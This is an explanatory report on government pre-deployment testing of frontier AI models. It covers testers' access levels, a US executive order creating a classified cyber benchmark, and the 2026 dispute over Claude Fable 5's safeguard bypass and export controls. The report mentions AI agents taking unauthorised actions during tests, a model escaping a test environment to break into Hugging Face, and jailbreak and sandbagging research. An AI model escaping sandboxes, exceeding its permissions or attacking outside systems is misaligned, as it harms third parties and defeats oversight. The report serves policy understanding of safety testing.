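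Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and one of the most useful parts is the log-probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A tester who can see these probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole answer. If a dangerous answer is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, it will produce that exact answer once in 10,000 tries on average (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001). The tester can work this out from a single pass through the model. A tester without the probabilities has to ask repeatedly and count how often the answer appears. The relative error of a count after n tries is about 1/√(np), where p is the true probability, so measuring one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million tries. Log-probabilities reduce the need for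 repeated requests but don't remove it, because each calculation covers only one exact wording and most dangerous advice could be worded in many ways.

Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. A tester might train it on a few hundred full, helpful answers to see whether this brings back a skill that the company's safety training had suppressed. Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the model's upper limit than prompting does. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, and for closed models that customers can fine-tune.

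White-box access lets testers observe and alter the activity inside a model while it works. They can also examine the effects of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, without taking a copy away. Researchers have used such methods on open models to find harmful behaviour and signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that ordinary questions missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so its advantages for testing the leading commercial models are still extrapolated from open ones.

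Internal documents also help by showing testers where to look. Charnock and colleagues distinguish information about training data, the product's set-up, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Companies can share any of these in outline or in full. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Full transcripts would have let METR judge whether OpenAI had tested well.

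It is unclear how much of the training data governments have seen. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data. Four months later, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more than basic outlines of its training data. Both accounts could be true if the researchers saw training data for the classifiers rather than the models.

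One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, a tester who can only query the model will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, even after reading the full list of training data. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk, with black-box tests for minor updates and fuller access for large jumps in ability. They consider grey-box access with substantial documentation "clearly within reach" for companies today. They based this judgment on what companies have disclosed, and governments may privately receive more.

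### How long testers get, and with which version

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most external evaluations. Testers have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI's pilot scheme had set aside one to two weeks for automated tests alone. The US framework of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 business days.

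Testers with one to three weeks can reuse existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to build agent software for the new model or to rerun tasks that went wrong. They may therefore miss a dangerous skill or raise an alarm over a result that a second run would have explained.

Narayan told the committee that UK AISI first sees models "well before deployment". But Maynard, an MP, cited interim results from a compressed testing window for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the developers' safety documents and offered the committee more detail. Both accounts can be true, since an institute can test a model thoroughly and still not see the last changes to its safeguards.

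A company that wants to give testers four weeks usually has to send them an unfinished model. During those weeks it may train the model further, change its filters or give it new tools. If it waits for the final version, the testers may have only days. The delivery date can greatly affect what testers find. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested, only the newer could complete both simulated attacks.

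It would help if testers used an early version to build their software and find the most worrying areas, then repeated a small set of tasks on the final version. This would work only if the company recorded exactly what had changed between the two and shared those records. Testers would also need the early version to stay available, or they could not tell whether a different score came from the model or from their own changes.

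Richer access can also save some time. Log-probabilities give a usable estimate from fewer runs, and a good description of the company's own tests lets outsiders avoid repeating them. But more documents help little without more time, because a tester with five days cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that a tester will leak, steal or misuse what they hand over. The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because anyone who copies them has the model. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

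Even small disclosures can reveal trade secrets. A language model typically calculates scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Because the scores depend linearly on that list, someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the list's length, which is part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues count this among the risks of sharing log-probabilities. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The same concern applies to CAISI's staff, since CAISI tests models from at least five competing companies.

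A version without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands, and so is a list of working jailbreaks. Giving access also makes work for the company, which has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, often in the busiest weeks before a release.

The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, has tried to turn these worries into something that companies and evaluators can negotiate over. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present an Access–Risk Matrix, a table that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. They developed it with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation groups, and with support from Google. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access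 helps the attacker but is not the main route, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
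| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The first row shows that keeping the weights private isn't enough to make a company safe, because an outsider with only an account can search for jailbreaks or use the model's answers to train an imitation. The last row applies to governments, because an agency that has tested five companies' models holds information about the weaknesses of all of them.

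Hurel and colleagues pair each risk with countermeasures. A company can guard against theft by keeping the weights in sealed hardware that allows tests but no copying, and by logging every session. Accounts can expire when the test ends. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy their data, or to report a dangerous discovery to the developer within a set number of hours. Charnock and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, several of which other industries already use for outside inspections. They think these measures can probably reduce the risks to an acceptable level, but admit that some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

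The matrix works better as a checklist than as a measurement. Its ratings rest on research, public incidents and expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Many of the real breaches they cite did not involve evaluators, and they left government regulators out of their study. Agencies have advantages that a small evaluation company lacks, such as security clearances and classified networks, but an arrangement like TRAINS also adds people and accounts to protect.

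The matrix also concentrates on what people might do with their access. Hurel and colleagues largely set aside misbehaviour by the model itself, which became the more pressing problem two months after they published. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 targeted real people. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access to measure the models' full ability. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In a separate case, a set-up mistake at the security company Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. Expiring passwords and logging would not have prevented either incident. Testers who remove a model's safeguards also have to control which systems it can reach.

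## How does the US classified testing framework work?

Since June 2026 the US government has had a second way to get unreleased models, alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 told national security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking ability and to work out how developers could volunteer early access to models that score above a set level. The agencies finished this voluntary arrangement, known as the framework, at the start of August. The White House has not published it, but the order is public, and the part on testing is only a few hundred words long.

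### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the order gives the work to Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to do it and had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

Paragraph (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. The agencies also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not give a figure for this threshold or describe the tasks.

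Secrecy prevents companies from training their models on the tasks, and it reduces the risk that realistic tasks will reveal which flaws and methods the NSA knows about. But it also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether a model near the threshold is above or below it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could run it themselves. The text in the Federal Register provides only for the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

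The NSA's director makes the "determination". Read strictly, that word could refer only to setting the threshold, because it follows a phrase about doing so. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) follows the more common reading, that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but not NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The think tank CSIS worries about political influence because the order also gives the White House chief of staff a role (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). As written, that role is small, since the departments consult the chief of staff through the National Cyber Director and the NSA still decides.

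Paragraph (b) describes the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, in order to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

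The 30 days come before the limited preview, which may start weeks or months before public release, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes them as coming before publication. The order has no rule for a company that skips the preview and releases its model to everyone at once. Thirty days is a maximum and there is no minimum, so a company that gave the NSA two days would be within the terms.

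Paragraph (c) stops officials from using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It doesn't stop Congress from requiring one by law, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that by July the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

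The order gives a company no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has wrongly labelled its model, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected, according to Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is only partly right, because the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have, so a company that stays out can probably avoid the label until release. The label creates no duties under the order, but it might still matter to customers or other officials. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the government could "weaponize" the director's discretion against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic.

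### From 90 days to 30

The order responded to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. After the company announced the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of large banks. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines.

The draft that reached Trump in May was much milder. It already had the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

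Accounts of why the signing was cancelled differ but are compatible. Some sources told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives couldn't attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Gizmodo, citing Politico, adds that Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Trump's own remarks are closest to Sacks's argument. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, so the industry was not united.

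The order that Trump signed privately on June 2 is almost the same document. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Companies had reportedly feared that 90 days would delay products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries' testers (The Washington Times, 2026). The second fear makes sense if allied testers count as "other trusted partners", because they would then have to wait until the American period ended.

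Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying releases. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, since "practically the same document" became policy. Cooksey's view fits the text better, but the shorter period limits what a willing company and the NSA can do within the framework. Ninety days would have left room for full red-teaming and some patching before partners got the model, while 30 days may not be enough for the testing alone. The cut changed little for companies that wanted to give less time, because the draft had no minimum either.

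CSIS doubts that the order will change how developers deal with the government, since most of the large ones already had agreements with CAISI. CSIS sees the order mainly as extending an existing practice to more agencies.

### What is known of the August framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by its August 1 deadline. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

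White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework the next day. Those three developers were among them, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Officials said they were talking to "many more" companies but didn't name them. An invitation to a briefing doesn't show that a company agreed to take part, and no full list of participants is public.

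Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the most detailed account of the framework's contents, relies on people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, is among the most advanced available ("state-of-the-art") and poses a risk to national security. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The order, by contrast, mentions only a cyber threshold and makes no exception for open models. The reported conditions might determine which models the NSA chooses to test, or they might be a loose summary of the classified threshold.

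The "state-of-the-art" condition could matter more as models improve, because a level of hacking skill that only the best model has today may be common in a year. If the agencies dropped the condition and kept the threshold at that level, they would soon have to cover many ordinary products. But keeping the condition may lead them to ignore a smaller company's model that is just as dangerous as the one that first caused alarm. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

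The framework's most important gap is that it excludes open-weight models. Developers can't recall these models after release, so testing them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models. But the administration also wants American open models to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and a testing period might put off developers who can easily publish without one. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

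Axios also reports that during the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Several officials would take part in the review rather than a single office. These rules partly address a July warning from the Congressional Research Service that holding sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials also asked companies to send versions as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, but it weakens Sacks's argument that the 30 days need not cause any delay, because a company that sends a nearly finished model has less work left to do while it waits.

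### One model's 30 days

Suppose a company plans to give a new closed model to a dozen security firms and infrastructure operators on May 31 and to start selling it at the end of June. The dates and test results in this example are invented, but the steps follow the order and Axios' account of the framework.

In early April the company asks whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for the government to answer. It provides 30 days of access to covered models, but doesn't specify how the NSA gets the access it needs to find out whether a model is covered. Suppose the company lends the NSA an April version, which scores just below the threshold. More training could push the May version above the threshold, and the order doesn't specify who should check again. In this example, the NSA runs the benchmark again in late April and decides that the model is covered.

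The 30 days begin on May 1. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the details to the framework, so the company and the agency have agreed before then on who may use the model and for what. By May 14, the testers have set up their software and finished the automated tasks.

On May 15 the model breaks into a simulated company network without help. The order doesn't require officials to tell the developer, but they probably will, and the developer can then strengthen its safeguards. The order also doesn't require testers to send the flaws that the model finds to its clearinghouse for patches. The NSA could still pass those flaws on, because it has a role in the clearinghouse too.

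The two sides discuss trusted partners on May 20. The company proposes its dozen firms. Officials want to add two regional banks and drop a foreign-owned security company. The order gives broad aims for choosing partners but no criteria, and doesn't say who decides if the two sides disagree. The company controls the model, so it could insist on its own list, but that would annoy an agency it will have to deal with again. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and therefore when UK AISI would get access to the model.

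On May 27 testers find that the model can hide traces of its activity better than they expected, and ask for two more weeks. The order has no procedure for an extension, and no test result requires a release to be delayed. The company refuses, and its partners get the model on May 31 as planned. The order doesn't specify whether the government keeps its access after that date, or how long it may keep the results.

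In June the company connects the model to a web browser and replaces one of its filters. The version it sells now differs from the one the NSA tested, but the order doesn't require the company to resubmit it. The process still takes planning time. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

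### What a cyber test leaves out

The order's threshold would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping a novice grow a dangerous virus. The reported "national security risks" in the August definition could be broad enough to include biology, but the only benchmark the order creates is for cyber. CAISI's agreements allow biological and chemical testing, so the government may still learn about such a model if its developer has signed one.

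A hacking benchmark is also weak evidence about loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. It measures whether a model can break into a system when told to, and two models with the same score may behave very differently without that instruction. According to Rozen's report, Anthropic disclosed that summer that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Strong hacking ability made these incidents possible, but testing ability alone could not have predicted which models would cause them. Testers would also have to observe whether a model takes opportunities it should not.

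A capability threshold also does not account for safeguards. It could cover both a model that refuses nearly every harmful request and one that refuses none, although releasing the second publicly would be far more dangerous.

The administration has since taken some interest in these other risks. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The 120-day clock runs until mid-February 2027. The task force is also building a system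 for companies to warn the government about hacks and jailbreaks. It has not announced a wider benchmark, and it did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting.

### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA has reasons to want new models besides judging their risks. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27, adding that the agency would make use of it. Defense One points out that access could mean using a model on the company's servers, running it inside a government network, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were talking to the agency or whether any had given it an unreleased model, so his remark doesn't show that the framework was already in use.

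A presidential memorandum of June 5, three days after the order, told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. By August, the NSA was using a version of Mythos experimentally. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that does this work can judge better than most whether a model would help an attacker, but it also has an interest in learning what the model can do for its own operations. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises companies to weigh the risks to their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part.

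The agency may now have more influence over releases than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all three did.

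In the encryption case, the warning came from the companies, and VandeHei doesn't mention the classified benchmark. The article also doesn't name the rejected models or connect them to the August framework. Section 3 gives officials no power to reject a model, so if the report is right, officials relied on either the companies' voluntary cooperation or some other legal power.

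## Why did early testing not settle the dispute over Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 is the fullest public case of a model that governments tested before release and reassessed afterwards. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it without a licence, and Anthropic shut it down worldwide until July 1. The testers knew about the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic had described in detail. But the two sides disagreed over how serious a partial bypass of its safeguards was, and they had not agreed what kind of flaw would justify withdrawing a model.

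### What testers knew before the release

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that flag requests about hacking and advanced biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. As long as the classifiers work, Fable 5 should be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8.

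Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would be far better at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test on part of an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed. Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the launch, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public model of this kind.

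Most of the late testing concerned the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. A public competition had drawn about 100,000 attempts by June 5 and produced only two successful jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single task. This is weaker evidence about Fable 5 because the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and could not automate their attacks through a programming interface. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

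UK AISI got further, according to its findings reproduced in the system card. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. These results were interim, and the institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

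Another outside partner, unnamed in the system card, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because its experts had developed their own attack. Together, the results suggest that the safeguards blocked known jailbreaks and slowed down experts who developed new ones.

The system card has no section on the US government's results, so the public does not know whether American testers found the same weakness. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This account does not show that anyone in government had approved the safeguards, since no procedure required officials to approve or object.

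### From release to shutdown

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

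The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

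Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter had no specifics. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could state this general fear without identifying which flaw in the safeguards would help foreign militaries.

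### What the bypass yielded

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the vulnerabilities it was shown as minor and already known.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, other models on the market already offered an attacker everything the bypass did.

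A real bypass of Fable 5's classifiers can yield little, partly because of how Anthropic set them. The company knew that classifiers that blocked only requests that looked dangerous would miss some that were. It therefore made them block many requests that were probably harmless too, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who tricks the classifiers may get answers only to requests within the margin, and those answers are of little use to a criminal. Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within this margin.

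Officials believed that the bypass went much further. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios' sources said it gave access to portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Neither article gives an example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround, while Axios reports only that the other five had called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

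Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and concluded that it did not describe a jailbreak. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as calling the results "capabilities defenders need". She has relevant experience, having advised on an international agreement covering exports of hacking tools, but she got the report from Anthropic. Outsiders still depend heavily on Anthropic and on people it chose to brief.

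CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order. They pointed out that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results, which agrees with Anthropic's tests. Their other argument, that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, is much weaker. The Firefox results make it hard to accept, at least for a comparison with Opus 4.8. A full bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have mattered a great deal, even if this one didn't.

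### Recklessness or overreaction

The administration objected to Anthropic's behaviour as much as to the flaw. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the export controls. Another source claimed that Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export control order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Several of Fox Business' sources said the company knew from officials that they would treat Fable 5's launch as the June order's first real trial.

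People close to Anthropic deny most of this. They say the first call contained no technical details, only a demand to remove the model, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether chief executive Dario Amodei could be reached. An official said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

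Almost all of this evidence is anonymous, and outsiders can't check it. More than one outlet has supported one part of the government's account, that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report of this. Even if he did resist, Anthropic may still have been willing to fix the model.

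The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a better argument for intervention than the officials did. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The center's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily get around those safeguards, the public version could pose risks large enough that governments would act on them in other industries. The argument depends on how easily and completely people can get around the safeguards. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, provides little evidence about either. UK AISI's unfinished work is more troubling, because the institute had already extended its jailbreak once and was trying to make it work on complete attacks.

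That work also seems to conflict with part of Anthropic's defence. In its June 12 statement, the company said it had not received even a narrow jailbreak of concern "that led to a harmful result". Three days earlier, it had published UK AISI's finding that a jailbreak sometimes produced several steps of malicious activity. Anthropic may have been counting only reports received after launch, or may have judged that weaker models would have given the same help, but it did not explain this in the statement.

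Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, no frontier developer could release anything. It aimed instead to make narrow jailbreaks unhelpful and universal ones very expensive, and it kept customer data for 30 days to catch attacks it had failed to block. The company accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, similarly called for clear rules and consistent standards.

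In July, a House committee asked how Commerce had reached its decision. "It wasn't based on a phone call," said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risk of letting the model spread. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said it didn't need their review.

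Less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and the demand to take the models down. CAISI could have tried to repeat the reported results in that time, but it could hardly have done a proper comparison with other models. The government may have had earlier test results or intelligence that it has not disclosed. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the Amazon report, but its case is weaker on whether testers had examined its safeguards long enough before launch.

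### How the models came back

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon report together. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. By Bove's count, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could decide who used it.

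Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

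It is unclear how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to lift the restrictions. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the decision to the export bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Diversion means a model reaching a forbidden user, and better safeguards are only one way to reduce the resulting harm. In *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the original concerns when the first restrictions were eased.

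Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately pledged to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models together with their safeguards, and to provide technical staff and computing power to help with the tests.

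If Anthropic was right about the Amazon finding, the new classifier added little security and made the product slightly worse. If the officials were right, it fixed a serious vulnerability, but only that one. Either way, the government gained more access to future models.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a model of similar ability. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials were responding to "Mythos-like" capability.

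OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. The company reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, in tests, the model's strongest version could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed the model below "Critical", a cyber risk threshold in its safety policy. But the company acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a gradual release.

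The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved each one, which was stricter than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It agreed to the request because it saw this as the fastest route to a general release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer networks.

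CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description in a statement published by Mitchell: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

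The official was right that the executive order requires no licence. But another source had told Axios in June that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI also agreed to the preview two weeks after Commerce used a separate power against its main competitor. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. A company in OpenAI's position could legally refuse, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

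Officials saw both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before launch, but this didn't prevent a dispute over either model, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew in advance what conditions the government would set. Officials raised their concerns about GPT-5.6 before its public release, so OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a new product, whereas Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical ability "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

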